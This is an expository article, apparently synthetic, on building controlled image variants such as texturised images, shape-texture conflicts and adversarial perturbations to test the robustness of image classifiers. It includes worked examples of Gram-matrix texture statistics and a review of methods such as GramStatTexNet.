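# Generating controlled input variants for testing the robustness of image classifiers

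## What a controlled variant is and what it can test

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names its category, such as "leopard". A controlled variant is a test image that a researcher makes from a reference image so that the two match in some stated properties and differ in others. If the classifier labels the reference correctly and the variant wrongly, the properties that differ are possible causes of the error. Researchers usually also need to know how people label the two images, because a changed answer is a mistake only if people would have given both images the same label.

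### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through a chain of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The numbers inside the chain are called activations. The final layer produces one number per category, called the class score or logit. The softmax formula converts these scores into positive values that add up to one, so a leopard photograph might get 0.8 for leopard, 0.1 for jaguar and the remainder spread over the other categories. The category with the largest value becomes the label.

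Training sets the constants, or parameters, in these calculations. An algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct category. Nobody specifies which properties of the photographs the network should use.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position in an image. A filter in an early layer might respond to an edge at one angle, or to a dark spot on a pale background, and later layers combine these responses over wider areas. On the usual account, edges combine into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole objects such as cars. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this the shape hypothesis. The architecture allows a CNN to work this way but does not require it,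 because a CNN can also classify many images correctly by adding up local matches wherever they occur in the image.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which instead starts by cutting the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels on a side, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and then applies layers of attention, in which every patch can draw information from every other patch. An extra vector that belongs to no patch collects the information for the final scores.

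A CNN's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern should be processed the same way wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations from data, so early ViTs needed more training images to match CNNs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on only about a million images scored a few percentage points below comparable CNNs, but matched or outperformed them when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

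### ImageNet and the 16 categories

That smaller training set was the part of ImageNet that an annual competition turned into a standard. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each one contained the intended object. Every image has a single label. A hand check of 1,500 test images found 5 wrong labels. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports a much higher error rate for ImageNet, with about 6% of labels plainly wrong, so some of a model's apparent errors on unaltered photographs are actually labelling errors.

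ImageNet's 1,000 categories are often more specific than the words people normally use. They include 120 breeds of dog, but someone who sees a German shepherd will normally just say "dog". In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) therefore grouped a subset of the classes into 16 everyday categories: five kinds of animal (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on one of the 16. For a network, the researchers added up the softmax values of the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the largest total as the network's answer. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

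Adding up the class values favours categories that contain many classes. A network that detected nothing useful in an image and gave equal values to all 1,000 classes would output "dog", because over a hundred breeds count towards that total. Geirhos and colleagues found that a CNN called ResNet-152 drifted towards "dog" or "bird" on one kind of distorted image. Under strong noise, it answered "bottle" to almost everything, which the number of classes in each category does not explain. A wrong answer on a badly degraded image may therefore reflect the network's default answer more than the image's content.

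### Why found photographs are not enough

In ordinary photographs, a leopard's patterned coat, four legs and long tail appear together, perhaps with a branch it is lying on. A classifier that used only one of these features could still label nine in ten leopard photographs correctly.

*One-shot Texture Segmentation* (2018) includes a small demonstration with leopards. Its model had been trained only to find a given texture in synthetic collages. Given patches of leopard coat, 32 pixels on a side, the model marked the matching area in ImageNet photographs. A photograph counted as a leopard if the marked area exceeded 30% of the image. This method scored 85% on the leopard class. The other classes were salamander, zebra, monarch butterfly and hedgehog, and the score would surely drop if jaguars and cheetahs were included. Still, 85% is respectable for a method that matches texture without identifying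 body parts such as legs or heads.

Comparing the model's accuracy with people's accuracy does not settle the question either. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compared people with a large collection of networks on 17 sets of altered images. Some networks scored higher than people on 12 of the sets, but people and networks misclassified different images. The networks tended to misclassify the same images as one another. The paper tentatively attributes this to shortcuts, which are cues that happen to predict the label in the training photographs and that any sufficiently flexible network will find.

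Errors on found photographs are hard to interpret. A leopard that the classifier misses may be half hidden, badly lit and facing away, all at once. A controlled variant changes only one of these factors, so a change in the classifier's answer points to that factor as the cause.

Removing a property from an image also makes the image strange, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to the missing property. Geirhos and colleagues found that CNNs coped much worse than people with black silhouettes and edge drawings. This could be because the networks rely on texture, or because they had not been trained on such images, a confound the researchers acknowledge. Unfamiliarity alone can greatly reduce accuracy. In the noise experiments with the 16 categories, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) fell to chance on images with uniform noise, although the two kinds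 of noise look much the same to people. A design is more convincing if it includes a second variant that is about as strange as the first but keeps the property under test.

### One leopard, four variants

Suppose the reference image is a photograph of a leopard that the classifier labels correctly. Here are four variants of it.

| Variant | What stays fixed | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spots rearranged | Texture statistics, which record what patterns occur but not where | The layout, and with it the animal's body |
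| Outline filled with another skin | The contours and the pose | The coat |
| Texture blurred | The outline, the pose and the broad colours | The fine pattern of the coat |
| Pixels changed imperceptibly | Everything that people can see | The pixel values, each by a tiny amount |

Rearranging the spots tests whether the model needs an intact leopard to give the right label, or only a leopard's colouring. Blurring the image tests how well the model classifies when texture is weak. Filling the outline with another animal's skin, such as an elephant's, is a harder test because the texture is now evidence for the wrong animal. Geirhos and colleagues made the best-known image of this type, a cat with elephant skin. A model could easily pass the blurring test and fail this one, because it may follow texture whenever texture is available but still use the outline when texture is weak. The two results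 would be consistent, since a model can rely on a cue without needing it.

Imperceptible changes have the longest history as a test of neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to report that a hardly visible perturbation could make a network misclassify an image. They found it by searching for the perturbation that most increased the network's error, rather than by adding random noise. Researchers call the perturbed image an adversarial example, and they still study the effect, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

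### Four outcomes, two of them failures

For any pair of reference and variant images, people may or may not see a relevant difference, and the model's output may or may not change.

| | Model's output stays the same | Model's output changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People see no relevant difference | Agreement | Excessive sensitivity |
| People see a relevant difference | Excessive invariance | Agreement that something changed |

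In classification, a relevant difference is one that changes the category people would name. Blurring a photo of a leopard is a visible but irrelevant change if people still call the animal a leopard. The bottom right cell is only a partial success, because the model's label can change when it should and still be wrong, as when people switch from "leopard" to "elephant" but the model switches from "leopard" to "teapot".

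*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines the two failures in symbols. D(x) is the label the model gives an image x, and O(x) is the label people give it. A variant x* exposes excessive sensitivity if O(x*) = O(x) but D(x*) ≠ D(x). It exposes excessive invariance if O(x*) ≠ O(x) but D(x*) = D(x).

They also distinguish three standards for "the same output": the same activations at some chosen layer, the same class scores, or just the same label. Identical activations at one layer guarantee identical scores and an identical label, since every later layer works only from those activations. The reverse is not guaranteed. Two images can share a label while the network represents them quite differently, so matching scores are a much stronger finding than a shared label. Jacobsen and colleagues found visibly different pictures to which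 an ImageNet network gave identical probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

The same mistake can count as either of two failures, depending on which reference image the variant is compared with. If people call the leopard with elephant skin a leopard and the model labels it an elephant, comparing it with the original leopard photograph shows excessive sensitivity, because the model's answer changed when people's did not. Comparing it with a photograph of elephant skin shows excessive invariance, because the model's answer stayed the same when people's changed.

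### When the answer ought to change

A classifier can give a steady output and still be useless. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every image, so that no perturbation can change it. The correct response to a variant therefore depends on label preservation, meaning whether people still assign the variant to the category of its reference. The output should stay the same unless the variant has lost that label.

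An imperceptible change preserves the label by construction. Whether a visible change such as blurring does so depends on both the image and the list of categories. Leopards have small rosettes, jaguars have larger ones with a spot inside, and cheetahs have plain spots. If the categories include all three animals, as ImageNet's do, a heavy blur may remove much of what people would use to tell them apart, so lower confidence from the model is reasonable. If the only categories are cat and truck, the same blur leaves the label clear.

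The rearranged spots raise a different problem, because people may not want to name an animal at all. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) allows for this with a "garbage class" for images that people cannot label. An ordinary classifier has no such class and must pick one of its 1,000 names, so the paper's definition counts an unchanged answer as a failure only if people agree on another category other than garbage. By this definition, a model that calls a scrambled coat "leopard" has not failed. It is probably fairer to expect the model's confidence to fall, because a model that is as confident as it was for the whole animal has missed a difference that people find obvious.

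Careful studies ask human raters whether a variant still has its original label, because no simple formula can replace their judgment. Tramèr and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original photograph, changing the pixel values by the same total amount, but only the pineapple edit removed the goldfinch. They also considered a distance measure that always places images with the reference's label closer to the reference than images with any other label. They proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

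The same difficulty affects adversarial training, the main remedy for excessive sensitivity. For each training image, an algorithm searches within a set bound for the change that most increases the model's loss, and the model then learns from the altered image under the original label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an early version. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its general form, in which training minimises the average loss under the worst allowed change. If the bound admits changes that alter what people see, the model learns to ignore those too and becomes excessively invariant.

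Experiments with controlled variants come in six main kinds. Researchers keep an image's texture and change its layout, give one image conflicting shape and texture cues, or remove shape, texture or colour. They also edit photographs with generative models. The last two kinds involve searching directly for images that look alike to people but not to a model, and for images that a model treats alike but people do not.

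## Making images that match a reference's texture statistics

To make an image with the texture of a leopard's coat but no leopard, a researcher measures the texture statistics of a photograph of the coat and then searches for another image with the same statistics. Each statistic is a number averaged over all positions in the image. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which statistics to match, because the new image will not look like a leopard's coat if there are too few and may be nearly a copy of the photograph if there are too many.

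In *Probing sensory representations with metameric stimuli*, the vision scientist Simoncelli quotes Jerome Lettvin's 1976 definition of texture: "A man has form; a crowd has man-texture." Similarly, one rosette on an animal's coat is a form, and a coat full of rosettes is a texture.

### Julesz's conjecture and the counterexamples

In 1962 the vision researcher Béla Julesz proposed that two textures look the same to people if their pixel statistics agree up to some order N. First-order statistics give the share of pixels at each brightness. Second-order statistics give how often each pair of brightnesses occurs at each distance and direction, and third-order statistics do the same for triples of pixels. A random scatter of equally many black and white pixels has the same first-order statistics as a chessboard with one-pixel squares, since both images are half black. Their second-order statistics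 differ, because on the chessboard the pixel to the right of a black one is always white.

Colour vision offered a precedent. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they produce the same responses in the eye's three types of cone cell, so three numbers are enough to predict a colour match. Simoncelli calls such pairs metamers and gives texture as a second example. Julesz was in effect asking how many numbers are needed to predict when two textures will look identical.

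Matching the first three orders is not enough, because textures with identical third-order statistics can still look different. Julesz in 1978 and Yellott in 1993 constructed such textures by hand. Matching higher orders is impractical. With 256 brightness levels, each arrangement of three pixels already has about 17 million possible triples, and a 224 by 224 image has only about 50,000 pixels from which to estimate their frequencies.

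Later researchers kept the form of the conjecture but changed the measurements. They applied filters to an image, computed statistics of the filters' responses, generated a new image with the same statistics and compared the two by eye. If the statistics capture everything that the visual system uses, the two images should look identical. A single pair that looks different shows that the set of statistics is incomplete. A pair that looks the same is weaker evidence that the set is complete, because the same statistics may fail on another texture.

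### Spectral scrambling

The simplest method that works on photographs is spectral scrambling. It uses the Fourier transform to express an image as a sum of striped waves, each with a width, an orientation, an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where the stripes fall). It then keeps the amplitudes and randomises the phases.

Bolaños, Orlandi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex*, used the Fourier transform to make comparison images for mice. They transformed a texture and an image of Gaussian noise, combined the texture's amplitudes with the noise image's phases, and transformed the result back into pixels. Taking the phases from an image has a technical advantage over drawing each one separately, because the phases of opposite frequencies must correspond for the result to have ordinary pixel values, and those of an image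 already do.

The amplitudes determine the average product of pixel values at every separation, so a phase-scrambled image matches much of its reference's second-order statistics. Berger and Memisevic (2016) point out in *Incorporating Long-Range Consistency in CNN-Based Texture Generation* that a sharp edge needs waves of many wavelengths to line up at one place. Random phases destroy this alignment, so the scrambled image loses the reference's edges. A scrambled leopard coat would be a cloudy pattern with blotches of about the right size but no rosettes.

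Even mice can easily see the loss. All 19 mice in the experiment learned to turn a wheel when they saw a texture and to hold it still for a scramble. Their average discrimination score was 2.1, where guessing scores zero. Scrambles are therefore more useful as controls than as texture matches. If a classifier still gives the right label after scrambling, the spectrum was enough for that label, and the test provides little evidence about finer texture.

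### Victor and Conte's binary textures

Victor and Conte's 2012 method gives exact control over an image's texture statistics but does not produce realistic images. Every pixel is either black or white, and the statistics are correlations between pixels inside a two-by-two window that slides over the image. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares it with two alternatives.

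Ten numbers describe such a window completely. One gives the overall balance of black and white, four describe pairs of pixels (side by side, one above the other, and along each diagonal), four describe the possible triples, and the last describes all four pixels together. Many images share any given set of ten values, so the method draws from the maximum-entropy distribution, the most random one with those values, to avoid adding any other regularity. With all ten at their neutral setting, the image looks as if a coin toss had set each pixel. Raising only the side-by-side correlation produces horizontal streaks.

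This method is useful for measuring how sensitive a viewer or a network is to one particular correlation, but not for testing how a classifier recognises leopards. De Paolis and colleagues generated binary textures from the Describable Textures Dataset, which holds 5,640 photographs from the web in 47 categories such as braided, striped and bumpy. The results were arrangements of black and white squares, unlike anything in a natural photograph, so a classifier trained on photographs would recognise little in them, however it uses texture.

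### Portilla and Simoncelli's wavelet statistics

Portilla and Simoncelli's method of 2000 measures real textures with a bank of filters called a steerable pyramid. Each filter responds to patterns of one size and one orientation, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do. In the version that Bolaños and colleagues used for analysis, the bank has four scales and four orientations, and the full list comes to 740 numbers in four groups:

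- Marginal statistics describe the distribution of pixel values, for instance whether it has a long tail of dark pixels.
- Spectral statistics describe how much of the pattern there is at each scale and orientation.
- Linear cross-correlations record how the filters' signed responses vary together.
- Energy cross-correlations do the same for the strength of the responses, whatever their sign.

The energy group recovers much of what spectral scrambling destroys. At a sharp edge, coarse and fine filters respond strongly in the same place, whether the edge runs from dark to light or light to dark. Bolaños and colleagues found that this group separated textures from their scrambled versions better than any other group.

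To make a new texture, the algorithm starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to satisfy each set of constraints in turn. Portilla and Simoncelli checked that each set was necessary by removing it and showing textures that became clearly worse without it. They also averaged the statistics of two textures, such as lizard skin and woven cane, hoping to get a texture halfway between them, but the result was a patchwork of the two. Gradually changing the statistics from those of a leopard coat to those of a jaguar coat is therefore unlikely to produce a graded series of variants.

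### Gram matrices of network features

*Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) replaced the hand-built filters with those of VGG-19, a CNN trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and replaced the carefully chosen list with a single kind of statistic. For every pair of filters in a layer, the method multiplies the two responses at each position and adds up the products. These sums form a table called the Gram matrix. If one filter responds to dark rings and another to tawny fur, the entry for the pair is large when the two patterns tend to occur together.

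For a layer with N filters and M positions, let Fᵢₖ be the response of filter i at position k. The averaged form of the Gram matrix, which Berger and Memisevic use, is

Gᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Gatys and colleagues leave out the division by M and correct for it later, which gives the same result. Suppose a layer has two filters and four positions, with responses F₁ = (1, 0, 2, 1) and F₂ = (0, 1, 1, 2).

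| Product | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F₁ × F₁ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| F₁ × F₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| F₂ × F₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

If we put the positions in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the responses become (2, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 1). The averages are still 1.5, 1 and 1.5, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Any other order gives the same averages, so the Gram matrix discards layout.

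The Gram matrix does record which responses occur together. If F₁ stays the same and only F₂ is rearranged, to (1, 0, 2, 1), the two averages of squares remain 1.5, but the average of F₁ × F₂ rises from 1 to 1.5. When Berger and Memisevic matched only the averages of squares, parts of different objects merged in the resulting images.

In a real image the filters overlap, so their responses can't be shuffled freely. Moving a piece of the picture changes the responses along its borders. Rearrangements that preserve the statistics therefore mostly leave small neighbourhoods intact, so a rosette can survive but end up elsewhere on the animal.

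The Gram loss measures how far a candidate image is from the reference. With the candidate's Gram matrix written Ĝ, the loss for one layer is

E = 1/(4N²) Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ)²

and the total loss is a weighted sum over the chosen layers. If a candidate in the small example had averages of 1, 0.5 and 1, all four cells of its table would be off by 0.5. The squared differences would add up to 1, and the loss would be 1/16. The synthesis then runs as a loop:

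1. Pass the reference through the network once and store its Gram matrices.
2. Fill a new image with white noise.
3. Pass the new image through the network and compute the loss.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
5. Adjust all the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 3.

This method uses the same backward calculation as network training, but it changes the pixels and keeps the network's parameters fixed. Gatys and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, for the adjustment in step 5.

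The choice of layers determines the size of the structures preserved from the reference. Matching only the first layer gave results with little more structure than spectrally matched noise. Matching every layer up to the fourth pooling stage gave textures that the researchers judged almost indistinguishable from the originals. From an ordinary ImageNet photograph, the method produced a texturised image, in which local patches look right but the overall arrangement is lost.

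Matching all those layers means matching about 852,000 numbers, more than the 196,608 values in an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours. Many of these numbers are redundant. Using one layer per scale reduced them to about 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality, and compression reduced them further to about 10,000. Matching only the averages of 1,024 filters, with no products, still gave recognisable results. Bolaños and colleagues made their mouse textures in nearly this way, from 1,472 averages in a related network. Style transfer also uses the Gram loss, adding a second loss to preserve the content of another image.

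### GramStatTexNet

A Gram matrix of VGG-19 features is hard to interpret, because nobody chose what the filters respond to. *GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses filters like Portilla and Simoncelli's and pairs them the way Gatys and colleagues pair theirs. The method filters an image at six scales and four orientations in three colour channels. It keeps three versions of each response: the real and imaginary parts, which differ in phase, and the magnitude. Together with 24 unoriented images that hold either the finest detail or blurred copies, this makes 240 filtered images. Pairing each with itself and with every other gives 28,920 averages, and nine simple pixel statistics bring the total to 28,929.

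Each of these numbers is a named statistic, such as the correlation between a fine and a coarse filter of the same orientation, colour and phase. DuTell and colleagues group these statistics into families by what the two filters share.

| Statistics | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Pixel mean, variance and standard deviation in each colour | 9 |
| Pairs of unoriented images of the same kind | 237 |
| Pairs that combine an unoriented image with another kind | 5,247 |
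| Pairs of oriented filters that differ in one attribute | 1,512 |
| Pairs that differ in several attributes but have the same phase type | 6,588 |
| Pairs of different phase types that differ in other attributes too | 15,336 |

The names let us see how textures differ. Chequered textures, for example, stand out most in the pixel statistics, probably because nearly all their pixels are either fully dark or fully light.

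DuTell and colleagues took 141 photographs, three from each of the 47 categories in the Describable Textures Dataset, synthesised each one with several methods, and scored the results with nine image-similarity metrics. The table shows the number of categories in which GramStatTexNet scored better than each of two older methods.

| Metric | Better than Portilla–Simoncelli | Better than Gatys |
| --- | --- | --- |
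| DISTS | 46 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| LPIPS | 45 | 9 |
| DreamSim | 42 | 9 |
| FSIM | 30 | 45 |
| SSIM | 30 | 46 |
| VIF | 38 | 44 |
| GMSD | 37 | 41 |
| HaarPSI | 40 | 42 |
| PSD-L2 | 35 | 32 |

GramStatTexNet outperforms Portilla and Simoncelli's method on every metric, but it uses more than three times as many statistics as the colour version of that method, which has about 8,400. The comparison with Gatys's method depends on the metric. Gatys's method scores better on the three that rely on trained networks, DISTS, LPIPS and DreamSim. DISTS and LPIPS compute distances from VGG features, which favours Gatys's method because it works by matching those features. DreamSim was trained on people's similarity judgments, mostly about objects.

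The wins in the other direction should also be discounted somewhat. DuTell and colleagues acknowledge that SSIM and FSIM suit GramStatTexNet's own statistics, and they added the last four metrics to address this. But SSIM, FSIM, VIF, GMSD and HaarPSI all compare two images location by location, and a synthetic texture is not supposed to match its reference at each location. In their tests on video, DuTell and colleagues call SSIM weak for this kind of synthesis. PSD-L2, which compares power spectra, is the only metric in the lower group that ignores position, and on it the majority shrinks to 32 of 47.

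GramStatTexNet still plausibly performs about as well as a representation 30 times larger, but the comparison used no human observers, and the images for Gatys's method came from an unofficial version of the code. A method by Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues, which uses a single layer of random, untrained filters and about 525,000 statistics, did slightly better than GramStatTexNet on quality. Gatys and colleagues had found that synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights, so training seems to matter for a deep network of that design but not for texture synthesis in general.

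To find out which statistics matter, DuTell and colleagues synthesised textures with one family of statistics left out, and then with only one family. No family was enough by itself, and even the largest, with 15,336 statistics, gave visibly degraded textures. Removing that family from the full list did little visible harm, so the other families must carry much of the same information. The exception was the family of 5,247 statistics that combines unoriented images with other kinds of image, because removing it clearly disrupted the textures.

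They also kept only the 1,758 statistics that most resemble the older hand-picked ones, namely the pixel statistics, the pairs of unoriented images of the same kind, and the pairs that differ in one attribute. These preserved only a coarse likeness. DuTell and colleagues take this as a sign that the classical approach misses most of what matters. That conclusion may be too strong, since the 1,758 approximate only a subset of Portilla and Simoncelli's list. The older method also correlates responses at neighbouring positions, while GramStatTexNet compares responses only at the same position.

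A further experiment ranked all 28,929 statistics by how well they helped recognise that two crops came from the same photograph. The 5,000 highest-ranked statistics produced acceptable textures, and the lowest-ranked produced extremely poor ones. Surprisingly, a random selection did better than the highest-ranked statistics, and in some cases 1,000 random statistics were enough. This is likely because the ranking favours statistics that differ sharply between textures, whereas synthesis needs constraints on every aspect of an image's appearance, including those that vary little between textures. A tester who shortens the list should therefore not keep only the statistics that best distinguish categories.

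### Textures from text prompts

Diffusion models can make textures without a reference image. They learn to remove noise from images step by step, and can then turn random noise into an image that fits a written description. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *On Synthetic Texture Datasets*, used a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion to build the Prompted Textures Dataset, which has 246,285 images in 56 texture classes. Their prompts combine words for style, spatial arrangement, colour and texture, as in "photorealistic randomized vivid red polka-dotted texture".

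One texture dataset began with five generated images for each of 96,768 prompts. Three filtering stages then each removed the weakest fifth of every class. The first removed images dominated by coarse structure, which tend to show objects. The second removed nearly uniform images, and the third removed those that matched their prompt poorly according to CLIP, a network that compares images with text. Nine people rated 900 images on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating for how well an image represented its description rose slightly, from 3.56 before filtering to 3.72 after.

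The model's safety filter flagged up to 60% of the early images as unsafe, although Hoak and McDaniel found nothing explicit in any of them. The word "paisley" triggered the filter almost every time.

A texture generated from a text prompt matches a description, not the measured statistics of a particular image. The description can be broad, as "scaly" covers fish, snakes and roof tiles. A dataset of these textures can show which textures a classifier associates with which objects, and Hoak and McDaniel use one to link braided textures to knots. But without an original photograph for comparison, it can't show how a classifier responds when a photograph loses its layout and keeps its texture. Steering a diffusion model towards a reference's measured statistics could combine the two approaches, which DuTell and colleagues leave for future work.

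### Where matching goes wrong

The optimiser rarely brings the loss to exactly zero, and the remaining error may be visible. Even at zero loss, the texture can be wrong, because different patterns can have the same Gram matrix. *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (Risser, Wilmot and Barnes, 2017) gives an example with one filter. If the filter's response is about 0.707 everywhere, its average square is 0.5. If the response is 0 at half the positions and 1 at the other half, the average square is also 0.5. The Gram matrices therefore agree, even though the first pattern is uniform and the second has strong contrast.

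The average square of a filter's responses equals their variance plus the square of their mean, so the mean and variance can both change while the average square stays the same. With many filters, the Gram matrix's entries for pairs of filters add constraints, but Risser and colleagues still found sets of responses with different variances and the same Gram matrix in every case they tried, with up to 64 filters. In practice, brightness and contrast can drift across a synthesised image, and the problem gets worse in larger images. Risser and colleagues address this by adding a second loss that matches the histogram of each filter's responses.

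Gatys's method loses long-range structure. On brick walls, it reproduces bricks and mortar but not the regular courses, because the Gram matrix only multiplies responses at the same position. Berger and Memisevic added products of responses a fixed distance apart. In the small example, multiplying each value of F₁ by the value of F₂ one place to the right and adding the results gives 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 for the original order and 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 for the order 3, 1, 4, 2, so the shifted products depend on the arrangement. Using a range of shifts restored the courses of bricks but increased computing time by about 80%.

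This remedy can be unsuitable for controlled variants because it can preserve an object's layout. When Berger and Memisevic applied it to a photograph of a face, the eyes stayed aligned, the hair stayed above the forehead and the chin stayed below the mouth. A tester who wants to remove an animal's body plan would therefore keep part of it.

Many images share the reference's statistics, and the starting noise determines which one the loop produces. One reference can therefore yield any number of variants, but some will match better than others. DuTell and colleagues synthesised 11 textures from five starting points each, and the results differed far more between textures than between starts. Some textures were also more sensitive to the start than others. On DISTS, where lower is better, a pleated texture scored 0.231 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and a polka-dotted one scored 0.454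 with a standard deviation of 0.053. The loop can also start from a structured picture instead of noise, an idea Simoncelli mentions and compares to adversarial examples.

**Small images leave little room for variation.** GramStatTexNet always uses 28,929 statistics, about the number of values in a three-colour image of 98 by 98 pixels. Smaller images have fewer pixel values to adjust than constraints to meet. The measured similarity between synthesis and reference rises steadily as images shrink, which may be partly because the synthesis reproduces the reference's layout.

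**The match covers only the chosen statistics.** Two images with equal Gram matrices may differ in any property that the Gram matrix does not record, some of which may matter to people. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) grouped the photographs of the Describable Textures Dataset into 47 clusters by their Gram matrices and compared the clusters with the 47 categories that human annotators had assigned. The best of 12 CNNs scored about 2.7 bits of information, while perfect agreement would have scored about 5.5. The gap is large, though some of it may be due to the clustering, which used a plain distance between Gram matrices and no labels.

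The choice of statistics can also favour the classifier under test. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct ImageNet label was among its top five answers for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The Gram matrix at that depth therefore contains nearly all the information VGG-19 needs to identify the object. Synthesis normally matches layers only up to the previous pooling stage, but if VGG-19 or a closely related network labels a texturised leopard correctly, the synthesis method is still partly responsible. Variants made with GramStatTexNet or with Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics avoid this problem because their filters don't come from a classifier.

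### Checking a match

A tester should measure the texture statistics of the finished file, at the size and in the format the classifier will receive. Rounding, clipping to the allowed pixel range and resizing happen after the optimiser stops, and each can undo part of the match.

The final loss is hard to interpret on its own because its scale depends on the layers and on how the formula weights them. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues use a different weighting from Gatys and colleagues, so their values are not comparable. The variation within the reference is a better baseline. Two patches of the same leopard's coat, for example, have slightly different statistics, and a good variant should be about as close to the reference as the patches are to each other. Checking each layer or family separately is useful because a low total can hide one bad mismatch.

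The next check concerns properties that the optimiser did not try to match. Bolaños and colleagues, for example, gave all their images the same mean brightness and contrast, and confirmed that each scramble had the same spectrum as its texture in narrow bands of frequency and orientation. Because the mice might still have been using the skewness of the brightness distribution, the researchers also made new images in which skewness could not be used to tell textures from scrambles. The mice did just as well. The equivalent for a classifier is to match the brightness histograms of variant and reference and run the test again. If the classifier's answers change, brightness partly explained the original result.

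The layout also needs checking, because averaging over positions does not remove it completely. One of Gatys and colleagues' references had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near that corner in the synthesised images. They found that some of VGG-19's filters respond strongly only along the edges of an image, and suggested that the blank border the network adds before filtering might be the cause. Metrics that compare images location by location, such as SSIM, can help detect leftover layout. A variant that has lost the layout should score no higher against its reference than an unrelated patch of the same texture does.

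The tester should make several variants of each reference from different starting noise and report how much the classifier's outputs vary among them. If four variants of a leopard image are labelled "leopard" and a fifth is labelled "honeycomb", the fifth may be a poor match, which the tester can check by comparing its statistics with the reference's.

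## Tests that keep the texture and change the layout

If a classifier still labels an image "leopard" when it keeps the rosettes but no longer shows the animal, a leopard's texture is enough for that label. Researchers have tested this with texturised photographs, textures synthesised from small crops, and painted animals whose pieces can be rearranged to form other animals. Some classifiers lose little accuracy, while others fail almost completely. How the researchers made the images probably explains much of the difference.

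### Why averaging can hide the layout

Many CNNs end in the same way. The last set of filters gives a response at every position, the network averages each filter's responses over all positions, and a linear readout multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. Let Fᵢ(k) be the response of filter i at position k, M the number of positions, wᵢ the filter's weight for a class, and b a constant. The first line below gives the score S for that class, and the second gives the score S′ after the positions change places in any order π:

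S = b + Σᵢ wᵢ · (1/M) Σₖ Fᵢ(k)

S′ = b + Σᵢ wᵢ · (1/M) Σₖ Fᵢ(π(k)) = S

The two scores are equal because the inner sum has the same terms in a different order. This holds for every class, so the label cannot change.

The derivation is about moving features, but a tester can only move pixels. *Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2020) points out that each final feature in ResNet-50, a CNN, draws on a window of 443 by 443 pixels, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. Moving the leopard's head can therefore change the features at every position, and the features can encode the arrangement before the network averages them. Only a network whose features each depend on a small part of the image must be nearly insensitive to layout.

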